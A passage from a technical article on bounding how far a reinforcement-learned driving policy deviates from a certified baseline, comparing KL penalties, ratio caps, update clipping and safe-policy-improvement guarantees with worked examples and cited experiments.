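The maximum ratio is less convenient because it doesn't always exist. If two normal distributions have the same spread but different means, the ratio grows without limit in one of the tails. A cap is possible only if the learned policy has a smaller spread than the baseline. In the drift example, reducing the learned policy's spread from 0.5 to 0.4 m/s gives a maximum ratio of 1.37. The car could therefore satisfy a cap of 1.4 at every decision and still drift out of its lane.

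No test can check the maximum ratio in every possible situation. Cloete and colleagues don't need such a test because they enforce their cap at each step. If the learned policy's distribution exceeds the cap in the current situation, they replace it with the closest normal distribution, as measured by KL divergence, that satisfies the cap. They can then derive a safety bound from the cap.

Some driving models write their plans as text, in fragments called tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, so a program can calculate the divergence for that step exactly. *FocusDrive* (2026) applies its KL penalty to every token the model generates, including references to relevant objects, a plan in words and the waypoints. Rewording the plan therefore counts as deviation even if the car drives the same way, while changing one digit in a waypoint could move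 the path by metres.

Complete texts or paths have too many possibilities to sum over, so programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. The simplest estimate averages ln(π/b) over actions drawn from the learned policy. In the example of the dangerous action, a batch of 100 decisions has a 90 percent chance of not including that action, and the estimate is then slightly below zero. If the action appears once, the estimate is about 0.07 nats, more than ten times the true value. Another estimate averages r − 1 − ln r, where r = b/π. It is never negative and usually varies less, but the batch is just as likely to omit the dangerous action.

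Training also requires the divergence's gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and an estimate that is correct on average can still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy alters both the log-ratio of each action and how often each action occurs, but differentiating the estimate directly captures only the first effect. With the simplest estimate, that effect averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise to training without moving the policy towards the baseline. With the alternative estimate, *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) shows that training converges to a different policy from the intended one.

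Shah and colleagues subtract the simplest estimate from the reward, which gives the correct gradient as long as the samples come from the current policy. Training was stable when they did this in their language-model experiments, but could become unstable when they added the same estimate directly to the training loss. A team should therefore measure the finished policy's deviation instead of assuming that the penalty worked.

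Occupancy measures usually have no formula. Laidlaw and colleagues collect simulated runs from both policies and train a second network, the discriminator, to guess which policy each combination of situation and action came from. If a combination occurs three times as often under the learned policy, the ideal discriminator gives odds of three to one that it came from that policy. The logarithm of those odds is the log-ratio used in the divergence formulas. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

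The discriminator is least reliable for rare events. In 10,000 decisions from each policy, the dangerous action would appear about ten times under the learned policy and almost certainly never under the baseline. These samples would show that the ratio is high, but not whether it is 100 or 1,000.

### Baselines that give no probabilities

A rule-based baseline may always choose the same action in the same situation. A neural network baseline does too if the car always executes the network's most probable action. Every other action then has a baseline probability of zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a KL penalty rules out any action with zero probability under the reference policy. KL(π‖b), chi-squared and the maximum ratio all become infinite if the learned policy ever chooses such an action.

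Total variation still works if the car chooses from a list of actions. If the baseline always waits for a longer gap and the learned policy takes the seven-second gap 60 percent of the time, the total variation between them is 0.6. Distance in metres works too.

Yang, Lu and colleagues face this problem because their reference planner outputs a single path. They place a normal distribution around the learned policy's path and calculate how improbable the reference path is under it. They call the result a KL divergence, but it is a negative log-likelihood. If the two paths coincide and the standard deviation is 10 centimetres in each direction, the formula gives about −2.8 for each point on the path, but a KL divergence can never be negative. The quantity can still serve as a penalty because minimising it pulls the paths together, but a limit on it in nats would have no clear meaning.

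A team could instead add artificial randomness to the baseline's action, but the KL divergence then depends on how much it adds. For a fixed difference in means and equal standard deviations, making both standard deviations ten times smaller makes the divergence 100 times larger. The safety evidence also applies to the deterministic baseline that the team tested, not to a randomised copy. This matters more for a certified baseline than for the pretrained networks in these experiments, which have no safety evidence to preserve.

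For the hesitant car, a ratio cap would limit rare dangerous actions, but the team would also need to compare occupancies to detect small changes that accumulate.

| Measure | What it responds to | What it can miss | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π‖b) | New actions that become common | Dangerous actions that remain rare; gradual drift | Little with a formula; noisy from samples |
| KL(b‖π) | Old habits that disappear | New rare actions | Little with a formula; needs the baseline's probabilities or actions |
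| Total variation | The total probability that shifts between actions | Large relative increases in rare actions | Little for a list of actions, even with a deterministic baseline |
| Chi-squared, on actions | Rare actions that become much more common | Gradual drift | Little with a formula; very noisy from samples |
| Maximum policy ratio | The largest relative increase | Gradual drift; whether the action is dangerous | A check at every decision; infinite for many pairs of policies |
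| Distance in metres | Changes in the planned path | Changes in probability; hazards beside the path | Very little |
| Parameter distance | Changes inside the network | Whether behaviour changed | Very little, but both networks need the same design |
| Occupancy divergence | Changes in where the car goes and what it does there | Rare events; details missing from the description of a situation | Simulated drives under both policies and a discriminator |

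## Setting the limit during training

With a measure of deviation chosen, the team has to build the limit into training. Most developers use a penalty, subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward. For a single decision, training then maximises

Σ π(a) · r(a) − λ · KL(π‖b),

where r(a) is the reward for action a and b(a) is again the baseline's probability. The penalty weight λ is the amount of reward that each nat of deviation costs.

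### What a penalty allows

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple formula:

π*(a) = b(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of b(a) · exp(r(a)/λ) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To check it, rewrite the objective in terms of π*. It becomes λ · ln Z − λ · KL(π‖π*). The first part does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when π equals π*.

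Training therefore multiplies each of the baseline's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Two actions with the same reward get the same factor. If the simulated oncoming cars always brake, pulling out right in front of one may get the same reward as a safe turn, and training will then raise both probabilities by the same factor.

The formula also limits the policy ratio, which is exp(r(a)/λ)/Z. If the best reward exceeds the worst by R, the ratio can be at most exp(R/λ). With R = 1 and λ = 0.1, that is e^10, or about 22,000. The learned policy could then take an action about 2 percent of the time even if the baseline takes it only one time in a million.

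Suppose the hesitant car's team values each second saved at 0.01, and taking a seven-second gap saves 20 seconds, so going earns 0.2 more than waiting. If rewards for all possible actions span a range of 1, the formula gives these results:

| Penalty weight λ | Probability of taking the seven-second gap | KL(π‖b) at that decision | Upper bound on the policy ratio of any action |
|---|---|---|---|
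| 0.2 | 5% | 0.02 nats | 148 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.14 nats | 22,000 |
| 0.05 | 53% | 1.4 nats | 485 million |
| 0.025 | 98% | 3.8 nats | 2 × 10^17 |

The team wants about 60 percent, so it needs a weight slightly below 0.05. At that weight, the bound on the ratio is useless. If a flaw in the simulator gave some one-in-a-million action a reward 1 higher than waiting, the best policy would take that action more than 99 percent of the time. The penalty keeps rare dangerous actions rare only if the reward does not favour them.

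The same formula applies at each decision of a longer drive if r(a) is the total reward the car can expect after taking action a, minus future penalties. The formula describes the result of perfect training, and a real run may stop well short of that.

It also depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Cornelisse and colleagues penalise KL(b‖π), for which the best policy is

π(a) = λ · b(a) / (ν − r(a)),

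with the constant ν chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Here no bound follows from R and λ alone. Take λ = 0.1 and a one-in-a-million action that earns 1 more than every other action. Under the first penalty its probability rises to 2 percent, and under this one to 90 percent. Because the baseline almost never takes the rare action, its enormous ratio counts for almost nothing. The only real cost comes from making the usual actions ten times rarer, which is 2.3 nats, or 0.23 of reward.

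### Penalties, caps and target divergences

Capping the KL divergence can produce the same policy as penalizing it. In the table, the best policy within a cap of 1.4 nats is the one produced by a penalty weight λ of 0.05. Each weight corresponds to a cap in this way, and λ is the extra reward per nat that the team would gain by loosening the cap slightly.

A penalty and a cap behave differently when the reward changes. Doubling every reward while leaving λ at 0.05 has the same effect as halving λ, and raises the probability of going from 53 to 98 percent. Under a cap of 1.4 nats, the probability stays at 53 percent. A cap also holds if a flaw in the simulator gives the policy a very high reward, although the policy may then deviate as far as the cap allows to exploit it. A team can also combine the two, as in the general training formula of Yang and colleagues, which applies a penalty within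 a neighbourhood that the policy may not leave.

Teams usually find it easier to say how much deviation they will accept than to guess the right weight λ, so they can choose a target divergence and let the program adjust λ. After each batch of simulated drives, the program measures the divergence from the baseline. It might double λ if the divergence is more than 1.5 times the target, and halve λ if the divergence is less than the target divided by 1.5.

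For the hesitant car, the desired change is a divergence of 1.68 nats at the turn. The program starts with the weight λ at 0.1, measures a divergence of 0.14 nats, and halves λ to 0.05. The divergence then settles at 1.4 nats, close enough to the target that the program leaves λ unchanged.

This procedure only approximates a cap. The divergence can exceed the target for several batches before the weight rises enough to correct it, so the team has to check the finished policy separately. The rule also pushes the divergence up toward the target when it is below it. If changing the policy would barely increase the reward, the program will keep halving λ until the penalty has almost disappeared, and the policy may then drift for no benefit. Setting a minimum weight prevents this.

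### Limits on each update

Many training algorithms already limit how far the policy moves, but they measure the movement from the previous version of the policy. The best known is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It collects a batch of drives with the current policy and estimates each action's advantage A, meaning how much better the action turned out than expected. It then updates the policy to maximise the average of

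min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its probability under the policy that collected the batch. The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range with the nearest end of the range. With the common setting ε = 0.2, raising a good action's probability by more than 20 percent brings no further gain.

Clipping removes the incentive for a larger change but does not prevent it. All actions share one network, so an update that favours one action can push another action's probability ratio outside the clipping range. Trust-region methods are stricter because they cap the average KL divergence between successive policies, often at around 0.01 nats, and look for the best update within that cap.

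These limits keep one unlucky batch from ruining the policy, but the policy can still drift far from the baseline because each update is limited only relative to the policy just before it. If the hesitant car's probability of going rises by 20 percent with each update, it passes 60 percent after 19 updates. At the same rate, the probability of the dangerous action from the previous section would rise from one in a million to one in a thousand after 38 updates.

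The total divergence can grow much faster than the sum of the divergences from each update. Suppose the car draws its sideways speed from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ. Moving the mean by Δ gives a KL divergence of Δ²/(2σ²), so a limit of 0.01 nats per update lets the mean move by 0.14σ each time. After 100 such updates in the same direction, the individual divergences sum to 1 nat, but the mean has moved by 14.1σ and the divergence from the starting policy is 14.1²/2, or about 100 nats. With σ = 0.5 m/s, a policy that began by driving straight now has a mean sideways speed of about 7 m/s.

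In general, n equal steps of δ nats in one direction end n² · δ nats from the start. If the steps went in random directions, they would mostly cancel, and the expected total would be n · δ nats, or 1 nat in this example. A reward that consistently favours one kind of change produces a total closer to n² · δ.

Driving experiments run far more than 100 updates. Cornelisse and colleagues trained on 20 billion steps in batches of about 524,000, so the policy that clipping compares against changed about 38,000 times. They clipped at 0.2 both with and without the KL penalty, and the policy stayed near its human-trained reference only with the penalty.

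Some systems, including *AutoDrive-R²* (Yuan, Qian and colleagues, 2025) and WorldRFT (Yang and colleagues), both clip each update and penalise divergence from a fixed reference model. According to Yang and colleagues, CRAFT instead penalises divergence from a running average of its own past versions. This smooths training, but the average eventually follows the policy however far it drifts. If the average moves 1 percent of the way towards the policy at each update, it trails a steady drift by about 100 updates. A team that wants to rely on the baseline's test results therefore needs a fixed reference.

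### Self-play with a human anchor

Cornelisse and colleagues ran the largest driving experiment with a fixed anchor, using a method they call spiced self-play. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the road users in a simulated scene and train by interacting with each other. The copies can learn habits that work among themselves but fail with people, such as driving through narrow gaps.

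The anchors were frozen imitation policies, each trained on a different amount of human driving. The learned policy started from random behaviour rather than from the anchor, and trained with a penalty weight of 0.075. In testing, it controlled one car among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes.

| Human data behind the anchor | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road | Clean drives |
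|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

With half an hour to three hours of data, at-fault collisions fell by about two-thirds. The differences between the last three rows of that column are within the reported margins of error. Serious injury becomes much more likely when a collision changes the car's speed by more than 15 mph. The share of at-fault collisions above that level fell from 23 percent without the penalty to 2 percent with it.

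One reason is that the penalised policies drove more slowly, taking 6.4 seconds on average to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds without the penalty. The reward discounts later success, which favours arriving as early as possible, and the human anchor counteracts this. The same effect would be a nuisance for the team with the hesitant car, since its anchor is the behaviour it wants to speed up.

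The ten-minute anchor reduced at-fault collisions but raised total collisions from 2.7 to 3.9 percent. The test counts a collision as the car's fault only if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it. The remaining collisions occurred in 2.5 percent of drives, against 0.6 percent without the penalty. Replayed vehicles cannot brake in response to the car, so they run into it if it slows down or stops where the human driver did not. Some real drivers would have braked in time, but these collisions still matter because a car that stops unpredictably is a hazard even if someone else hits it.

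All the anchors also increased the share of drives that left the road. These results show that a penalty can make self-play more compatible with human traffic. Because the anchors themselves drove unsafely, the results are weak evidence about the effect of holding a policy close to a certified baseline.

The penalty also lowered the at-fault collision rate in harder traffic, from 4.9 percent to between 2.1 and 3.0 percent in the 200 scenes where the car's path crossed the most other paths. The number of training scenes mattered more than the penalty. Policies trained on only ten scenes had at-fault collision rates of 46 percent without the penalty and 35 percent with the half-hour anchor.

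### How the weight was chosen

Cornelisse and colleagues report results for only one penalty weight. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) had earlier compared nine weights between 0.001 and 0.2 in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* and found that 0.06 worked best overall. That project used the same idea on a much smaller scale, training on 200 scenes for 140 million steps.

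At that weight, a policy driving among replayed human traffic in new scenes collided in 14.7 percent of attempts, compared with 27.3 percent without the penalty. But it left the road in 9.3 percent, compared with 7.0 percent without it. The off-road rate rose as they increased the weight, which they attribute to the policy copying some of the mistakes of the anchor, which left the road in 19 percent of the same tests.

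The comparison also varied from run to run. When training was repeated with ten random seeds on 50 scenes, policies without the penalty had an average collision rate of 3.3 percent, compared with 5.0 percent for policies with it. Individual policies with the penalty ranged from 3.5 to 7.9 percent, a spread large enough to hide the difference between two neighbouring penalty weights. These rates are similar to those found when one policy controlled every car, a setting where human conventions matter less.

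Yuan and colleagues compared three penalty weights for a model that reasons in text before it outputs a path. With weights of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06, the average distance from the human driver's recorded path was 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20 metres. They chose 0.04, but the distances differ by at most two centimetres, so performance was not very sensitive to the weight within this range. The car never acted on its own plans in this test. The comparison also doesn't show whether the penalty was needed, because they did not test a weight of zero and the reward, which was based on closeness to the recorded path, speed and steering, already discouraged unusual driving.

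### Training with and without a penalty

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MindDrive*, did compare their KL penalty with a weight of zero. In their system, a language model chooses a short command, such as "slow down" or "change lane left", and a second model turns it into a path. After imitation training, they refined only the choice of commands, using 44 routes in the CARLA driving simulator. The policy earned +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding, running a red light, ignoring a stop sign or leaving the route. They penalised KL in the same direction as Cornelisse and colleagues, with a weight of 0.5.

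They tested on 220 short routes. The driving score runs up to 100 and combines progress along the route with deductions for traffic offences.

| Policy | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 75.9 | 49.3% |
| Refined without a penalty | 74.7 | 46.7% |
| Refined with a bonus for varied choices | 75.7 | 49.2% |
| Refined with the KL penalty | 78.0 | 55.1% |

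Without the penalty, further training made the policy slightly worse than its starting point. With 220 routes, the standard error of each success rate is about three percentage points, so the penalty's 8.4-point gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The policy eventually got worse with more training, despite the penalty. The table shows results after two passes of collecting drives and training on them. After four passes the score had fallen to 74.1, and after five to 73.7, below the imitation policy, with the penalty weight still at 0.5. Success in overtaking scenarios fell from 76 to 49 percent. Fu and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting to recent experience. Developers who use a constant penalty therefore still have to decide when to stop training.

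Sheng, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, reached the opposite conclusion about the penalty with an indoor robot. They took a navigation model trained on a large set of demonstrations and refined it with rewards for reaching the goal and keeping clear of obstacles. They set the KL weight to zero and state that removing the penalty improved performance, but they give no figures for that comparison. Across 1,111 tasks in unfamiliar homes, the refined policy succeeded 58.7 percent of the time and the original 52.0 percent.

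The researchers limited how far their policy could change by clipping each update and freezing most of the network, training only 12 million of its 174 million parameters. When they trained the whole network instead, the success rate averaged 52.0 percent, no better than the original, and varied much more between runs. Removing the clipping reduced the method's success rate to 55.3 percent. Freezing seems to have partly replaced the KL penalty used elsewhere, but it doesn't bound behaviour, because changes to the last few layers can alter every action.

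### Why the results differ

The experiments used different anchors, and a penalty pulls the policy towards whatever its anchor does, including its mistakes. The robot's original policy failed almost half its tasks in unfamiliar homes, so staying close to it hurt performance. The ten-minute driving anchor had the same problem. A heavy penalty does less harm when the anchor is better, but the anchor does not need to be good at everything, since even the weak half-hour anchor improved the policy trained with it.

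A penalty for deviating from the anchor helps the policy less when the reward already covers more of good driving, though a detailed reward can still be wrong. Cornelisse and colleagues used a reward with no terms for comfort, following distance or speed, so the anchor had to supply all three. Sheng and colleagues rewarded clearance and smooth paths directly.

A policy can drift further the longer it trains. Fu and colleagues collected only about 220 drives per pass, so their policy could easily overfit. The penalty helped for two passes and then failed. The self-play policy trained on decades of varied simulated driving, and its main problem was settling on habits that people do not share.

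The weights are hard to compare across systems because training can rescale the rewards. Yuan and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues both use an algorithm that samples several plans for the same situation, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. If one plan in a group of six earns 0.001 more than the rest, it receives an advantage of about 2, the same as if it had earned 1 more. After this rescaling, the bound exp(R/λ) no longer applies with the original reward range. A weight of 0.04 in one system may be stricter than 0.5 in another, so a team that copies a weight from a published paper should measure the divergence it produces.

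### Choosing a value

All these experiments chose the limit for its effect on driving performance. A team with a certified baseline has another requirement, which is that the learned policy must stay close enough for the old evidence to be useful. It could proceed as follows:

1. Work out the divergence that the wanted change needs. For the hesitant car this is 1.68 nats at a seven-second gap and almost nothing elsewhere. Averaged over a ten-minute drive with one such gap, it is only 0.0003 nats per decision, so the team should set a separate target for unprotected turns.
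2. Work out the largest deviation that the safety argument can tolerate. If this is smaller than the wanted change needs, no penalty weight will satisfy both, and the team has to gather new evidence or confine the change to fewer situations.
3. Train with a range of weights, each about two or three times the last, and include zero. Use several random seeds for each weight.
4. For every finished policy, measure the divergence at each type of situation, the largest policy ratios found, the wanted behaviour and the rate of safety violations in closed loop.
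5. Choose the largest weight that reliably produces the wanted behaviour, even if a smaller one earns more reward. Then test that policy on scenarios that played no part in the choice.

The fifth step differs from common practice, in which developers pick the weight with the best score. A slightly higher score is a poor reason to accept more deviation if the score is only a proxy for safety.

A limit is too tight if the reward barely improves and the car still waits at seven-second gaps. Another sign is that the policy repeats the baseline's known errors and makes more of them as the penalty weight increases, as happened with the off-road rate in the 2024 experiments. Before loosening the limit, the team should check that the reward favours the wanted change. If the simulator seldom produces a seven-second gap, the car may still hesitate even with no penalty.

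If the limit is too loose, the divergence keeps growing after the reward has levelled off, so the policy is changing without getting better at its task. Results may vary widely between seeds, or skills not practised in the new training may decline. The policy may also drive well among copies of itself but badly among recorded humans. In tests by Cornelisse and Vinitsky, switching from copies to recorded humans raised the unpenalised policy's collision rate from 8.9 to 27.3 percent. The team should also check the individual actions whose probabilities rose most, since one of them may be dangerous even when the average divergence is on target.

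## What a deviation limit guarantees about safety

Training a driving policy within a deviation limit sometimes lets a team use a theorem to make a claim about the policy before testing it. A cap on the policy ratio keeps the violation probability below a stated multiple of the baseline's. Safe policy improvement gives high confidence that the learned policy earns at least about as much reward as the baseline. Trust-region theory shows that a small enough training update won't lower the expected reward.

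None of these results alone shows that the car became safer. The ratio cap sets an upper bound on risk, but that bound is never lower than the baseline's risk. The other two results are about reward. If the reward is −1 for a drive that breaks the safety condition and 0 for any other drive, then more reward means fewer violations. But if the reward also counts the seconds saved at junctions, reward and violations can rise together.

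### How a ratio cap limits risk

The bound of Cloete and colleagues comes from comparing how probable the same drive is under two policies. A drive with T decisions has probability

P(drive) = P(s_0) · Π π(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

The first term is the probability of the starting situation. Each decision then contributes the probability that the policy chooses the action and the probability that the world responds as it did. Under the baseline, only the policy's terms are different. Dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels everything except the product of T policy ratios. If no ratio exceeds a, the product is at most a^T. Adding up all the drives that break the safety condition gives

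violation probability of learned policy ≤ a^T · violation probability of baseline.

The team doesn't have to know how traffic behaves or which actions are dangerous, because the terms for the world cancel. It also doesn't need a reward that measures safety. But the factor a^T grows very quickly:

| Cap a | Factor over 21 decisions | A baseline bound of 0.009 becomes | Factor over 90 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
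| 1.01 | 1.2 | 0.011 | 2.4 |
| 1.05 | 2.8 | 0.025 | 81 |
| 1.12 | 11 | 0.097 | 27,000 |
| 1.25 | 108 | 0.98 | 530 million |

A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 90 in nine seconds. Over that time, a cap of 1.05 per decision would raise the hesitant car's bound from 0.0016 to 0.13. The team would need a cap of about 1.008 for those nine seconds, or about 1.0001 for a ten-minute drive, to keep the bound from more than doubling.

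Raising the probability of a seven-second turn from 2 to 60 percent, as the team wants, would exceed such caps. If the team accepts a tenfold rise in the bound, the logarithms of the policy ratios along any drive can add up to at most ln 10, or 2.3. One such turn contributes ln 30, or 3.4. Even if each drive contained only one such turn and the policies matched at every other decision, the bound would rise thirtyfold, from 0.0016 to 0.048.

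A limit on KL divergence gives a looser upper bound on the violation probability for the same change. If we sort all possible drives into those with a violation and those without, the KL divergence between the policies' probabilities for these two groups can't exceed the divergence over whole drives, which here is 1.68 nats. That still allows the violation probability to rise from 0.0016 to about 0.36.

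The formula a^T gives the worst case, in which every ratio along a failing drive reaches the cap. This can nearly happen when a failure takes many small errors in a row. The drifting car described earlier satisfied a cap of 1.4 and left its lane after about 65 decisions. Since 1.4^65 is about 3 billion, the theorem gave no protection against that drift.

Other failures take only one bad decision. Suppose a baseline fails in 0.9 percent of 21-decision runs, always by choosing one dangerous action that it is equally likely to choose at any step. With a cap of 1.25, the failure rate could rise only to about 1.1 percent, but the formula gives an upper bound of 98 percent. Cloete and colleagues attribute this looseness to multiplying the probability of every possible drive by a^T, which makes the probabilities add up to a^T instead of 1.

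### Enforcing the cap

Ordinary training doesn't keep every ratio below a, which is why Cloete and colleagues replace any distribution that exceeds the cap with the closest one that satisfies it, a step called projection. For a normally distributed action with baseline mean m_b and standard deviation σ_b, the maximum ratio is

(σ_b/σ) · exp((m − m_b)² / (2(σ_b² − σ²))), provided that σ < σ_b.

If the car chooses several actions at once, such as steering and acceleration, the program multiplies their maximum ratios, so a single limit applies to the actions combined. Projection takes milliseconds, and if it fails, the car can use the baseline's distribution.

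When the cap a is close to 1, projection lets the mean move by only about ln(a) baseline standard deviations. If the baseline's sideways speed has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s and a is 1.05, the mean can shift by 0.024 m/s. Over nine seconds, that shift would move the car about 22 centimetres, while the bound on its violation probability rises about eightyfold.

When the baseline varies its actions more, the learned policy can deviate further within the same limit, because a given shift in the mean action produces a smaller ratio. This is a drawback in driving, since passengers would prefer a baseline that doesn't vary its steering at random.

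### What happened when researchers tested it

Cloete and colleagues tested their method on a simulated point robot that had to get past a hazard to its goal. They trained a baseline with a limit of 100 decisions, but it needed only about 14 on average, so they shortened the limit to 21 to keep a^T small. They had already reduced the rate of decisions tenfold for the same reason. The baseline's bound of 0.009, from about 10,000 episodes, applies to the limit of 21.

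They then tried to make the robot faster and ran 1,000 test episodes at each cap. As the cap rose from 1 to 1.25, the bound calculated in advance rose from 0.009 to about 1. The bounds calculated from the test episodes stayed near 0.025, the baseline's bound for 1,000 episodes, so the advance bound was extremely pessimistic.

At a cap of 1.12, the average length of a successful episode fell 2.1 percent, from 14.0 to 13.7 decisions. A team that wanted this small improvement with a guarantee would have to accept a risk ceiling eleven times as high.

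The experiment compared two ways of obtaining the faster policy. One was a pre-trained policy that drove straight at the goal and ignored the hazard, with projection added only when the robot ran. The other started as a copy of the baseline and trained with projection switched on, using a version of PPO called Projected PPO. Each update compares the new policy with the projected policy that collected the data, so the policy learns from what the robot actually does.

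| Result at a cap of 100 | Pre-trained policy | Policy trained with projection |
|---|---|---|
| Average path | Through the hazard | Around the hazard |
| Measured bound on violations | Much higher than the baseline's | About 0.025 |
| Average successful episode | 11.3 decisions | 12.0 decisions |

Both policies satisfied the same cap, so the cap can't explain why only one avoided the hazard. At a cap of 100, a^T is 10^42, so the theorem guarantees nothing about either policy's safety. The safer result depended on training, and the team could discover it only by testing.

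Using data to choose the limit may give a less pessimistic guarantee. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use data from a safe policy to calibrate how far an untested policy may act on its own while meeting a risk level set by the user. Their guarantee holds for a finite amount of data. But their experiments cover tasks such as question answering and biomolecular engineering, so they don't show how much freedom the method would allow a car that makes thousands of linked decisions.

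### Why trust-region guarantees say little about driving

The guarantee behind trust-region methods is about expected reward. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that a learned policy π and an earlier policy b satisfy

J(π) ≥ J(b) + G(π) − C · max KL(b‖π), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)².

Here J is the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. G is the gain predicted by trying the learned policy's actions in the situations that the earlier policy reaches. The maximum is the largest KL divergence in any situation, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action.

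The last term covers the prediction error that arises because the learned policy reaches different situations. If two cars choose different actions with probability at most α at each decision, they have separated by decision t with probability at most tα. The error at that decision also depends on the policies choosing differently there, which contributes another factor of α. Adding up t · α² over a discounted drive gives α²γ/(1 − γ)². The proof then uses the fact that α² is at most the maximum KL divergence.

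If training maximises the right-hand side, the expected reward cannot fall, because leaving the policy unchanged already achieves J(b). The same holds for each later update, so after 100 updates the policy's expected reward would still be at least as high as the original's, even if its behaviour had drifted far away.

But at a discount factor of 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε. Suppose ε is 1 and the total reward for a drive lies between −1 and 1. A maximum KL divergence of 0.01 nats then lowers the guaranteed reward by 396, which makes the guarantee useless because the reward can't fall below −1 anyway. The desired change at a seven-second gap, which is 0.81 nats in this direction, lowers it by about 32,000.

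To keep that term below 0.01, the maximum divergence would have to stay below 2.5 × 10^-7 nats. Within that limit, the team could raise the probability of taking a seven-second gap from 2.00 to at most 2.01 percent.

A lower discount factor γ would give a smaller C, but at ten decisions a second, a γ of 0.99 already discounts later crashes heavily. A crash ten seconds ahead counts 37 percent as much as an immediate one, and a crash a minute ahead counts 0.2 percent as much. A policy could therefore improve its discounted reward by postponing crashes, even if the reward counted only crashes. Choosing γ so that 1/(1 − γ) equals the 6,000 decisions in a ten-minute drive reduces this problem but raises C to about 144 million times ε.

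Schulman and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty from their theorem would make training steps very small. Their practical algorithm instead caps the average KL divergence, because enforcing a limit in every situation is impractical. In their experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, capping the average worked about as well as capping the divergence in every situation, and the algorithm usually improved the policy. These are good reasons to use the algorithm for training, but the theorem's guarantee does not apply to it.

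*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that an update with an average KL limit of δ can lower the expected reward by at most √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is now the largest average advantage of the new policy in any situation. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 1,400 times ε.

Newer methods still make the same substitution. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) cites the worst-case guarantee but limits the average over a batch, because the average is easier to compute. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the theory to neural networks that learn a model of their environment during training. It proves that updates within a suitable neighbourhood of the current policy improve it steadily, and its algorithm matched or beat strong alternatives on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. These results still concern reward, and the neighbourhood moves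 with the policy instead of staying around a certified baseline.

### Copying the baseline where data are scarce

Safe policy improvement starts from recorded data. Given drives collected by the baseline b, the aim is to find a policy π such that

P(J(π) ≥ J(b) − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The learned policy's expected reward may fall below the baseline's by at most ζ, except with probability δ. A team that chooses ζ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 wants 95 percent confidence that the policy's expected reward will be no more than 0.01 below the baseline's.

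*Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) builds on a method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). SPIBB counts how often each action appears in each situation in the data. If the count is below a threshold, the learned policy must copy the baseline's probability for that action in that situation. SPIBB also builds a model of the world from the data and chooses the remaining probabilities to maximize reward in that model.

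This rule addresses the problem of extending old evidence to unfamiliar behaviour, but the team can change little with the evidence it has. The hesitant car took only 200 seven-second gaps in its 10,000 test drives, so with a threshold of 1,000, the learned policy must keep taking those gaps 2 percent of the time. A threshold of 100 allows it to take them more often but weakens the guarantee.

The guaranteed loss is

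ζ = (4V/(1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2·S·A·2^S/δ)) − predicted gain,

where N is the threshold, S is the number of possible situations, A is the number of actions and V is the largest possible total reward. The predicted gain is how much the learned policy beats the baseline in the model. Consider a tiny driving problem with 1,000 situations and two actions, a discount of 0.99, V = 1 and δ = 0.05. To bring the first term down to 0.1, the team would need more than 22 billion examples of every action whose probability it wanted to change.

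*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that these guarantees require substantial data, and presents SPIBB with a user-chosen threshold as a practical alternative. The method can work well even if the formal guarantee is weak. Simão and colleagues describe a benchmark of randomly generated problems in which SPIBB and a softer variant were the most reliable of the methods compared. The softer variant allows small changes in how often the policy takes rarely tried actions, but it weights each change by the uncertainty about that action and limits the total.

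Another approach is to evaluate a finished policy before accepting it. In *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024) accept an update only if a lower bound on its expected reward exceeds the current policy's estimated reward. They calculate that bound from old drives, multiplying each drive's reward by the product of its policy ratios so that drives the new policy would make more often count more.

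This product also gives a^T. After 90 decisions with a ratio of 1.05 at each, one drive can have 80 times its original weight, so a few drives can dominate the estimate. Simão and colleagues note that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the task. They also warn that the resampling method behind this kind of lower bound tends to be too optimistic.

In tests, Hu and colleagues' planner received 44.7 percent more reward than one trained with PPO when other cars cut in suddenly, and 108.2 percent more in emergency braking. The planner also used a rule-based policy as a safety check, so the gains don't come from the statistical test alone. We can't tell from a gain in total reward how much the risk of a collision changed.

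### Using a rule-based driver as a fallback

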